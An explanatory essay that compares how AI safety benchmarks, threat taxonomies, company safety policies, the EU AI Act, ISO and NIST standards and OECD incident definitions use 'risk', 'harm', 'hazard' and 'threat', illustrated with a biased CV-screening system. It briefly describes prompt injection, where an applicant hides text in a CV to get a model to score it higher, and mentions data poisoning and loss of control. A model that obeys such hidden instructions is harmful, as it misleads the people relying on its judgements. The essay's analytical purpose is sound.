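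Steimers and Schneider noticed this problem elsewhere in their list. They left out "safety", which earlier writers had included, because a system's safety results from its reliability and robustness. The same argument applies to fairness, but they kept it, probably because they organised the list around the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which have an ethical component as well as a technical one.

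They also checked the list against the investigations of several fatal accidents, a test few other authors have tried. For each accident, they asked whether working through the list would have made an assessor look at the fault that caused it. Some of the accidents came from weak hardware, which the list lacked, so they added it. This is a useful test of only part of the list, because fatal accidents can reveal a missing entry about hardware or sensors but are unlikely to reveal one about privacy.

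### "Hazard" as a kind of chatbot answer

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, publishes tests for chatbots and classifies what it tests as "hazards". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first version, says writers must separate a harm from its origins. It borrows an international standard's definition of hazard, "source or situation with a potential for harm", and then lists 13 hazard categories, including "violent crimes", "hate" and "defamation".

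The violent crime category covers chatbot responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes. The hazard is the response, while the crime itself would seem to be a harm, or at least an event that causes one. If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the explanation is a hazard whether or not the reader ever builds one, much as a wet floor is a hazard before anyone slips. This is consistent with how safety engineers use the term, but it can look wrong to someone who reads only the category names and not the definitions.

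In a few categories, the response itself is almost the injury. A response counts as defamation if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation, and as a privacy violation if it contains sensitive, non-public information such as bank details. Such a response may already have done some damage once the user has read it, whereas a bomb recipe injures no one until someone acts on it.

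The 2024 version was a trial run with tests for only seven of its 13 categories, and it came with a warning not to use it to assess real systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a benchmark of 12 categories and 24,000 prompts. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Elections, formerly a separate category, became part of "specialized advice". MLCommons has since added tests in French and Chinese, and tests of whether users can get around a model's safeguards, but the benchmark still has 12 hazard categories.

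Ghosh and colleagues note that people often use hazard, harm and risk interchangeably, and they commit to defining each term separately. But their overview, a couple of pages earlier, describes physical hazards as "threats that could cause direct physical harm" and nonphysical hazards as "risks" that may cause psychological, social or economic damage. This inconsistency probably doesn't affect the test, because the people who judge responses follow detailed rules for each category, but it could easily mislead someone who reads only the overview.

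The same document warns that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users asking for something they shouldn't get. A high rate of bad responses therefore shows how a chatbot handles such requests, but not how often people make them or what they do with the answers. The test also covers only what MLCommons calls content hazards, which arise from the text of a single reply. It leaves out bias, which MLCommons says takes a longer context or repeated interactions to detect, so the CV system could pass and still reject women.

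The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that promotes open AI development, gives a different reason for the choice of word. It says MLCommons uses "hazard" because the taxonomy focuses on activities that are usually illegal. But Vidgen and colleagues give illegality as only one of three grounds for including a category, alongside heightened danger to society and heightened danger to individuals. The AI Alliance's explanation also fits the list badly, since the list includes financial advice without a disclaimer and sexual content for adults, and neither is generally a crime.

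The choice between "hazard" and "harm" may hardly matter to people who build such tests. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, describes how they define "categories of hazard (or harm)" and then write or collect prompts to match. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a burglary can write the same prompts whether the category is called a hazard or a harm.

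### Threats without an attacker

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) uses "threat" much more broadly than security specialists, who would expect a list of threats to be mostly about attackers. Huwyler, who teaches compliance and risk management at a business school in Madrid, wrote the taxonomy for companies that need to estimate how much money AI failures could cost them. It has nine domains and 53 "sub-threats".

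Some of these are threats in the ordinary security sense, such as "targeted data poisoning", in which someone plants bad examples in a model's training data. But three of the nine domains need no attacker. They are biases, unreliable outputs, and drift, in which an unchanged model gradually loses accuracy as the world changes. Together they hold 15 of the 53 sub-threats. Huwyler says unreliable outputs occur "without external manipulation".

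NIST also counts honest mistakes and failing equipment as sources of threat, and a finance director setting money aside for losses has no reason to care whether an enemy or an accident caused them. Huwyler fairly complains that lists of attacks alone miss the failures companies meet most often. But the wide sense of "threat" doesn't explain everything on the list. The domain on biases includes "representational harm" and "allocational harm", which Shelby and colleagues classify as types of harm, so what happened to the rejected applicant in the CV case counts as a harm in one framework and a threat in the other.

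Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and classified all of them, 81 as misuse and 36 as unreliable outputs. Broad categories make complete coverage easy to achieve, and it is not evidence that the categories are all of one kind. The paper is also inconsistent about which failures were most common. The methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases, while the results section puts misuse far ahead and describes the count for biases as low.

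"Vulnerability" causes similar trouble. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read, like the applicant who hides text in a CV to get a higher score. Huwyler describes a well-known list from the security organisation OWASP as a list of vulnerabilities, with prompt injection as an example, but classes prompt injection as a threat in the new taxonomy. Both labels are reasonable. The vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably tell its instructions from its data, and the threat is the person who exploits this. A developer could reduce the vulnerability by changing the system, but would have to deal with the threat in another way, such as banning the person's account.

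MLCommons applies the word "vulnerable" to people. In the 2024 version of its benchmark, one of three imaginary users is a "vulnerable" adult, which Vidgen and colleagues define as someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. Disaster researchers use the word in a similar way. So a team that reviews a chatbot for "vulnerabilities" might consider only software flaws or only suicidal users.

### Whom do AI companies have in mind?

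Large AI developers mostly use "threat" in connection with their safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a company promises certain precautions if its models become capable of certain things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by April 2026.

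A "threat model" in this setting is an account of the steps by which something could lead to harm, so it means the same as a "risk pathway". Zhang gives three common ones: an AI model helps people build biological weapons, helps them carry out cyberattacks, or automates AI research. The third doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Touzet and colleagues, by contrast, use "threat modelling" only for pathways with an adversary.

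A company tests its model's capabilities in an area such as biology, and the promised safeguards apply if the result crosses a threshold. A dangerous capability is a hazard in the safety engineer's sense, because it could contribute to harm but doesn't harm anyone by itself. How much it contributes depends heavily on who has access to it. For example, a model that can explain undergraduate biology adds little to a professional virologist's knowledge but more to a beginner's.

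The policies are vague about who the attacker is. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's, from April 2026, refers at one threshold to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, and at a higher one to well-resourced groups. Meta's, from the same month, refers to "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. The most exact description, and one of the oldest, is from the start-up Magic, which in 2024 specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing.

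Zhang argues that these differences make test results hard to compare. Two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk even though they started from "different threat premises". Developers often want to know a model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people could already do without it. If one laboratory assumes a novice and another assumes an expert, they measure the increase from different starting points.

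Zhang describes a study from March 2026 in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave one group of novices access to several leading language models and limited another group to ordinary internet searches. The novices with the models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. Experts could not have improved fourfold if they already answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly on their own, since nobody can score above 100%. A laboratory that ran the same test on experts would therefore probably report a much smaller effect from the same models.

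The assumed attacker also affects fully automated tests, where no human takes part. Zhang asks whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model succeeds at some step of a cyberattack in 1% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

which is about 5% for five attempts and 63% for a hundred. An attacker with little time or money might manage only the five. One laboratory could report that the model nearly always fails and another that it usually succeeds, and both would be right about the attacker they had in mind.

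Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run a test, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for instance, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang does not ask companies to agree on which attackers to worry about, but intends the descriptions to make any disagreement visible.

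This seems right, if limited, and would take developers little effort, but the evidence for it is weaker than the argument. Zhang shows that the published policies use different words, but gives no example of someone drawing a wrong conclusion from comparing two laboratories' results. Companies may also have more detailed descriptions that they don't publish, in some cases for security reasons. Some of the passages Zhang collected hardly describe an attacker. For example, the entry for the Abu Dhabi company G42 includes "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage", which are techniques.

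Zhang argues for a shared list of attributes with an example from finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found in 2022 that the correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in which attributes the agencies chose explained 38% of the divergence. Agreeing on a list of attributes would not remove the other causes, which explain most of the divergence.

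The six attributes also leave out intent. NIST tells assessors to judge an adversary's intent and choice of target as well as capability, whereas Zhang's profiles cover only the capacities that would help someone do harm. A well-funded university laboratory would score high on nearly all six attributes. Leaving out intent is acceptable when designing a test, because the tester assumes that the attacker wants to succeed. But an assessor estimating a risk would also need to know how many people with those capacities want to hurt anyone.

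### Do AIAAIC's accusations hold?

AIAAIC has publicly accused several organisations of confusing these terms. *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece by Pownall and Kanayama (2025), gives four examples. One of the complaints is about the treatment of AIAAIC's own taxonomy, which Charlie Pownall, AIAAIC's founder, co-wrote.

The clearest example is a Microsoft taxonomy that, according to Pownall and Kanayama, classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. The guidance for product teams that AIAAIC used in its own comparison is titled *Types of harm*. A faulty fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong, so it is a vulnerability rather than a harm, and their complaint is sound. The error may matter little in practice, because a product team working through the list should consider fail-safes whatever the heading.

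The second complaint concerns a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on large-scale risks to society. Pownall and Kanayama object that it lists "security breaches" as a type of harm, next to monetary loss and reputational damage. Their objection is reasonable, because a breach is an event that may or may not lead to a loss. But AIAAIC's own taxonomy does much the same. It lists "confidentiality loss", defined as the unauthorised sharing of sensitive information, and "privacy loss", defined as the exposure of someone's private life or personal data through cyberattacks or similar means. If exposure is a harm in those entries, it is hard to see why a breach that exposes data should not be one. Abercrombie and colleagues also include Critch and Russell's paper in a table of "harms taxonomies", although its title describes it as a taxonomy of "societal-scale risks".

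The third complaint is that the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, cited AIAAIC's taxonomy as a taxonomy of hazards. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage and explicitly set causes aside, so AIAAIC is right about the taxonomy's stated purpose. The mistake is more understandable given the taxonomy's contents, since entries such as "over-reliance" and "impersonation" are things that lead to harm.

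Pownall and Kanayama also say that a Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. They don't name the paper, but they probably mean the 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. If so, its headings support at least part of the complaint, because they present hazards, harms and uses all as kinds of risk.

In their opinion piece, Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts "that will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred, so the two differ only in timing. They add that a hazard is usually "a form of future threat". But a risk in the safety sense may never lead to anything, and a hazard such as a wet floor exists now. Their definitions also don't cover Microsoft's fail-safes, because an inadequate fail-safe is neither damage that has happened nor an impact that will happen.

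### One false answer under five labels

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether they can still appeal an eviction and gets the false answer that the deadline has passed. The tenant does not appeal, and so loses the flat. In the risk pathway, the false answer is an event, its source is the model's tendency to make things up, and the harm is the loss of a home.

Shelby and colleagues would put the false answer under "information harms", which include the spread of misleading information, whether intentional or not. Abercrombie and colleagues have a similar entry, "information degradation", and a separate one for loss of access to housing, where an annotator could record the lost home. Both groups count the false information as a harm even before the tenant acts on it. Their reason is that false information damages what a whole society knows, which is more plausible for a million false answers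 than for one.

Ghosh and colleagues have no category for falsehood as such. The answer is legal advice, so it counts as a hazard if it lacks a disclaimer, and the people who judge responses have instructions not to check whether it is true. A false answer would therefore pass if it told the tenant to consult a lawyer, and a correct one would fail if it didn't. The rule makes sense for a test that has to judge thousands of responses cheaply and consistently, but a chatbot with a good grade for "specialized advice" may still give a lot of bad advice.

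Huwyler classes the false answer as a threat, even though nobody threatened the tenant. Yampolskiy's scheme would classify it by how the system became unreliable, so its category could depend on whether a programmer made a mistake or somebody deliberately fed the system false information.

| Framework | What the false answer counts as | Entry | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | The result of a cause | "By Mistake" or "On Purpose" | How the system became unreliable |
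| Shelby and colleagues | Harm | "Information harms" | It spreads misleading information |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harm | "Information degradation" | It gives people false beliefs or leads them to bad decisions |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Hazard | "Specialized Advice" | It gives legal advice without a disclaimer |
| Huwyler | Threat | "Factual Hallucination" | It is false, and nobody manipulated the system |

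## Why do laws and standards define risk differently?

Laws and standards define risk differently mainly because they protect different people. Some standards help an organisation reach its goals, so they treat any uncertainty that affects those goals as a risk. Product safety law keeps dangerous goods off the market, so it always defines risk in terms of harm to somebody. Both approaches now apply to AI, so a CV-screening system that looks profitable under the first can look unacceptable under the second.

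### The official wording

The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definition. Its wording deliberately matches ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the two main international standards bodies published in 2014 for people who write safety standards. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, links the Act's definition to Guide 51 and contrasts it with definitions based on "the effect of uncertainty".

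The Act does not define "harm" or "hazard". The officials take both definitions from other EU product law, where harm is injury or damage and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Guide 51 defines harm more narrowly, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk" in terms of its severity, intensity, probability, duration and whom it could affect. The final 2024 Act dropped this definition but kept the phrase. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt from the strict rules if they pose no "significant risk of harm", so the meaning of "significant" can decide whether those rules apply.

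ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management from 2018, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect can be good, bad or both. ISO 31073, its 2022 companion vocabulary, repeats the definition. Two AI standards from 2023, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, take the same approach.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide from 2023, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This definition resembles Guide 51's, but the consequences can be positive, as in ISO 31000.

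| Document | What risk is | Who or what it can affect | Can the effect be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Probability and severity of harm | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | No |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | People's health, property, the environment | No |
| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Whatever the objectives cover | Yes |
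| NIST's AI framework | Probability of an event and size of its consequences | People, organisations and wider systems such as the environment | Yes |

Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* divides these documents into "organisational" and "product safety" approaches and puts NIST's framework in the first group. That placement is debatable because NIST counts harm to people as well as to the organisation. The division is still useful, but Leone de Castris distinguishes the other terms less carefully. The table of "AI hazards" at the end of the post includes damage to property and health, which are harms.

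### Managing an organisation and selling a safe product

The organisational definition suits the people who use it. Hospitals, banks and chains of shops all have to decide how much uncertainty to accept in pursuit of their goals, and a manager who considered only possible losses would never open a new branch. A manager whose firm adopts AI faces the same kind of choice. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European draft of ISO/IEC 23894, lists it under company organisation and management.

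Touzet and colleagues note that many experts object to counting good outcomes as risk. They also consider ISO 31000 less relevant to advanced AI, because the danger extends beyond the developer to society. The first objection is partly about wording, since a manager can weigh gains against losses whatever they are called. The second is more serious, because when the company gains and others lose, adding the gains and losses together can hide the losses.

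EU product safety law focuses on the product being sold. Toys, machinery and medical devices share a set of rules in which the law sets safety goals and technical standards supply the detail. The manufacturer must check that a product meets those goals before selling it. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as product safety legislation "at heart". The Act treats an AI system as a product and requires its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to make it safe.

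The Act also covers fundamental rights, which *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* identifies as a departure from other product safety rules. The Act's definition of risk is harder to apply to rights. An engineer can estimate how often a saw cuts a finger and how badly, but it is much less clear how to rate the severity of an invasion of privacy that the victim never notices. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with Carnegie Mellon University, calls this a puzzle because the word "risk" implies a calculation, while rights call for a qualitative judgement.

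### The CV-screening system under each definition

In the CV example, 1,000 qualified women apply in a year, the system wrongly rejects 100 of them, and 40 of those lose €5,000 each. We can also assume that the system saves the employer €30,000 a year in recruiters' time, and that enough qualified men apply to fill every post. There is a 2% chance each year that the rejected women sue and win €500,000.

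A manager who follows ISO 31000, and whose only objective is to fill posts cheaply, would put the expected cost of a lawsuit at €10,000. Subtracting that from the savings leaves an expected gain of €20,000 a year. If the women never find out why the system rejected them, there is no lawsuit and the gain rises to €30,000. The manager's calculation leaves out the €200,000 that the women have lost between them.

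Under Guide 51's definition of harm, the system may look even safer, because lost income is not an injury and, on an ordinary reading, not damage to property either. An assessor could count the illness of a woman who became sick after months without work, but not the other losses. So the AI Act could not have covered discrimination in hiring by adopting Guide 51's definition alone, and had to include fundamental rights as well.

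The European standards bodies have drafted a standard that makes this addition explicit. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, or "interference" with fundamental rights, and interference counts even if it causes no detriment. In the draft's example, reading another person's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy even if it has no further consequences. If the CV system's rejections are unlawful discrimination, all 100 women have suffered harm, including the 60 who soon found equally good jobs. The probability of harm is then 0.10, compared with the earlier figure of 0.04, which counted only lost income. A lawyer might also count women whom the system marked down but still passed.

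| Definition applied | What the assessor counts | Result for the CV system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, with cheap hiring as the only objective | Savings and lawsuits | Expected gain of €20,000 a year |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Injury, illness, damage to property | Little or no risk |
| NIST's AI framework | Consequences for the women and the employer | 0.10 chance of a wrongful rejection, with losses and gains |
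| Draft European standard | Interference with rights, injury, illness | 0.10 chance of harm, with no obvious price |

The definitions also lead to different remedies. Suppose having a recruiter read every rejected CV costs €25,000 a year and cuts wrongful rejections from 100 to 10. If the chance of a lawsuit falls in proportion, the employer saves €9,000 in expected damages, so the manager would turn the idea down, even though the women's losses would fall by €180,000. Insurance would suit the manager better because it covers the damages and leaves the software as it is, but it does nothing for women who never sue.

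Article 9 of the Act, which covers risk management for high-risk systems, sets an order of priorities instead. The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against those that remain, then give users information and, where appropriate, training. Insurance would not satisfy any of these requirements. In the CV example, the duty falls on the company that sells the system, so it might have to correct the skew or build a review step into the product.

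An assessor can also find a risk under ISO 31000 but not under the Act. If the system passes 200 unqualified men, the interviewers waste weeks and the employer loses money, but this does not by itself injure anyone or violate anyone's rights.

The comparison is a little unfair to the organisational approach. An employer can make fair hiring one of its objectives, and then every unfair rejection counts. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and societies. Harm to people and losses to the organisation often occur together. Leone de Castris gives the example of a company that processes personal data illegally, which violates people's privacy and also leads to legal costs. But the company may bear no loss when the victims don't know what happened or can't afford a lawyer, and these are often the people with the most to lose.

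In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu cite a real example of such software, an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men over women. They contrast the EU's approach with a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which they describe as based on harm instead of risk. The bill counted economic loss to an individual as a harm and dealt with "biased output" separately, so lost income and unfair rejection would have fallen into separate categories. It lapsed in January 2025, when Canada's parliamentary session ended.

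### Why the existing standards do not fit the AI Act

The choice of definition has legal consequences in Europe because of harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these technical standards and, once it is satisfied with them, lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Adopting the existing ISO/IEC standards would have been quickest.

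The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, examined that option. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards partly covered the Act's requirements. On risk management, however, the JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by Soler Garrido and other colleagues, found that the ISO/IEC work takes "a very different approach in terms of risk objectives and definitions".

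The JRC researchers' main objection is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. For the same reason, they want providers to choose data measures that address the specific risks to people, not only broad organisational goals. For example, hiring records with few women might be good enough data for an employer who only wants competent staff, and still cause discrimination.

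Two of their other objections have little to do with vocabulary. The first is that the ISO/IEC standards concentrate on how an organisation runs itself and contain little about the particular product. The second is that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of compliance, because there is nothing definite to comply with. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it would have failed this test even if it had used Guide 51's definition of risk.

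The brief's views are not necessarily the Commission's, though the Commission's own webinar slides list nearly the same problems. These problems don't make the ISO/IEC standards unsuited to their original purpose. The researchers suggest that new European standards could reuse parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

### The European standard meant to fill the gap

The task went to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies. The original proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, was to compare Article 9 with ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 and fill any gaps. By September 2024 the committee had declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO/IEC. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the reason was the "specificities of the European context".

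CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228, is for providers of AI systems, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". It discusses ISO 31000 on a single page near the end.

iTeh Standards, a company that sells standards, reproduces many of the draft's definitions on its page for *AI Risk Management*. The draft takes "risk" and "hazard" directly from Guide 51 but rewrites "harm" to include interference with rights, and to count damage to property or the environment only when it can affect people's health or rights. A warehouse robot that crushes a pallet of televisions causes harm under Guide 51, but under the draft it does so only if somebody's health or rights are at stake.

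The draft also links safety terms to security terms. Cyber threats and vulnerabilities can cause a hazard, and a cyber threat can itself be a hazard, much as Khlaaf proposed. The draft defines "vulnerable group" separately, in a sense closer to the one used in disaster research. Such a group can include people whose circumstances make their livelihood depend on the system's decisions, such as the applicant with no savings.

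The definitions still leave the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider. The draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level. An annex gives advice on setting these criteria for fundamental rights, and the definitions separate rights that nobody may ever limit from rights that the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. For the first kind, multiplying probability by severity seems irrelevant, since no interference is permissible, however unlikely or mild. For the second, two providers could disagree about whether the same 0.10 chance of a wrongful rejection is acceptable.

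The draft went out for comment in May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), set a deadline of 9 July, while the German consultation on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ran from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut that lets the committee skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments would then wait for the next edition, so a flaw in the definition of harm reported in 2026 could still be in the first published version.

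The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and most other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The JRC researchers had reported that agreeing on the scope of new standards was often difficult, but it isn't clear how much of the delay came from disputes over what risk means.

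By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had reached the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and it took effect on 14 October. If the risk management standard appeared on schedule and took as long to take effect, providers could rely on it from about July 2027, leaving only five months for any further delay before the duties begin.

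On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). It is reasonable to want to know who wrote the draft's definitions, since they could affect whether a rejected applicant counts as harmed.

Even a finished standard may not settle how terms are defined. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) build machine-readable vocabularies from the Act and the ISO standards. They warn that the terms in the European standards are not necessarily consistent with those in the Act. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report on the key terms across the standards, but the report will be for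 information only.

### Systemic risk

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" separately, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

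This definition doesn't fit well with the Act's general definition of risk. Article 3(2) defines a risk as a probability and a severity, neither of which can have an impact on a market, though a harm or an event can. The definition also refers to "actual" negative effects, which are no longer a matter of probability. The drafters seem to have used "risk" here in its everyday sense of something bad that AI might do.

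The Act also uses "systemic" in a narrow sense, for risks from general-purpose models only. Suppose that 5,000 employers buy the CV system. The same women would then face the same skew at all of them, and many people would call that a systemic problem. But software trained only to rank CVs is not a general-purpose model, so under the Act its risk is not systemic, however many employers use it. The system is instead classed as high-risk, and Article 9 applies. If the seller had built it on a leading language model, that model's developer would have to assess systemic risks, and the seller would have to assess the risks of screening CVs.

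Developers of these models can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These are mostly types of misuse or failure rather than injuries. But the code separately lists sources of systemic risk, including what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It also requires signatories to model how a risk could lead to harm and to estimate the harm's probability and severity. In practice, this makes the code's treatment of systemic risk close to the safety engineer's definition, though the Act's wording is not.

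The code takes some of its methods from organisational risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The provider must also promote a "healthy risk culture". A bank's risk officer would recognise most of these requirements. A company can use the same committees and reporting lines to protect its profits or to protect the public, as long as everyone on the committee knows which of these is the goal.

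The code doesn't have the legal force of a harmonised standard, and signing it brings no presumption of compliance. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### The EU–US list of terms

European and American officials also tried to agree on vocabulary directly, through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. In May 2023 the council published a list of 65 AI terms it considered essential to risk-based approaches, with shared definitions and notes on how each side understood the terms, followed by a revised version in April 2024.

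The list was not binding, and it came late. NIST had published its framework in January 2023, four months before the list's first edition, and EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act by April 2024. The list could help officials understand each other's documents, but it could not change how the framework or the Act defined risk.

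## How do incident databases separate harm that happened from harm that might?

Several organisations keep public records of things that have gone wrong with AI, and each has to decide how to treat events that harmed nobody. Many borrow terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, which uses "incident" for harm that has happened and "hazard" for harm that might happen. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines five terms for the OECD.

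| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, to a serious violation of rights, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
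| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | An event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | A hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

An ordinary incident can involve harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the lost income alone would make the CV case an incident. Perset and Aranda describe all five definitions as drafts or working definitions, and let each country decide how bad an incident must be to count as serious.

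### Why the OECD chose these words

The definitions followed a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) found that "incident" already had several meanings. In US and EU aviation rules, an incident is an occurrence other than an accident, so a fatal crash is not an incident. The international scale for nuclear events uses "incident" up to level three and "accident" from level four. EU rules on medical devices count any malfunction as an incident, whether or not it hurts a patient.

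The OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it caused harm, so the term is closer to what a crash investigator calls an "accident". But "accident" suggests that nobody meant any harm, and Perset and colleagues point out that people also use AI maliciously. "Serious incident" is even more confusing, because in EU aviation law it means that an accident was highly probable, while for the OECD it means that somebody died or something comparably bad happened.

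An early OECD draft had four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. A near miss was an event in which an AI system almost caused harm and only circumstances prevented it. The OECD experts later classed near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to decide when an event had come close enough to harm.

### Is a missed stop sign a hazard?

Suppose a company sells self-driving cars with a known defect that makes them miss some stop signs, to extend an example from Perset and colleagues. One car drives through a junction without stopping, and a cyclist swerves to avoid it and is unhurt. A week later, another of the cars hits somebody.

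Safety engineers call the defect itself a hazard, even while the cars are parked. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a separate term, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm, such as the missed stop. Under the OECD's definition, the missed stop is an AI hazard.

| What happened | Safety engineering | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells cars with the defect | Hazard | AI hazard, if a defect counts as a "circumstance" |
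| A car misses the stop and the cyclist swerves | Hazardous event | AI hazard |
| A car hits somebody | Harm | AI incident |

The defect is harder to classify under the OECD's definition. It is a lasting condition rather than an event, so it counts as a hazard only if "circumstance" includes such conditions. Perset and Aranda probably intended this, since they say hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The stocktaking had also listed poor-quality training data and the lack of human review as possible hazards, and the CV system has both problems. But Perset and Aranda also include "AI-related risks" under hazards, so the term now covers sources of harm, near misses and risks.

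The OECD counted near misses as hazards, which avoided the hard question of how close an event came to causing harm. This also gave up the much easier distinction between an event and an ongoing condition. The company can remove the defect by recalling the cars, whereas investigators can only learn from a missed stop. The choice does suit the OECD, which finds its cases in the news, because a missed stop is more likely to be reported than a defect that has not yet caused trouble.

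### What the OECD changed in 2025 and 2026

The OECD seems to have kept its 2024 definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the definitions of incident and hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) still quotes the 2024 definition of an incident as the OECD's own.

The 2025 framework added a common format for reports, with 29 items that the OECD selected from 88 in four existing schemes. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including severity, which has the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other".

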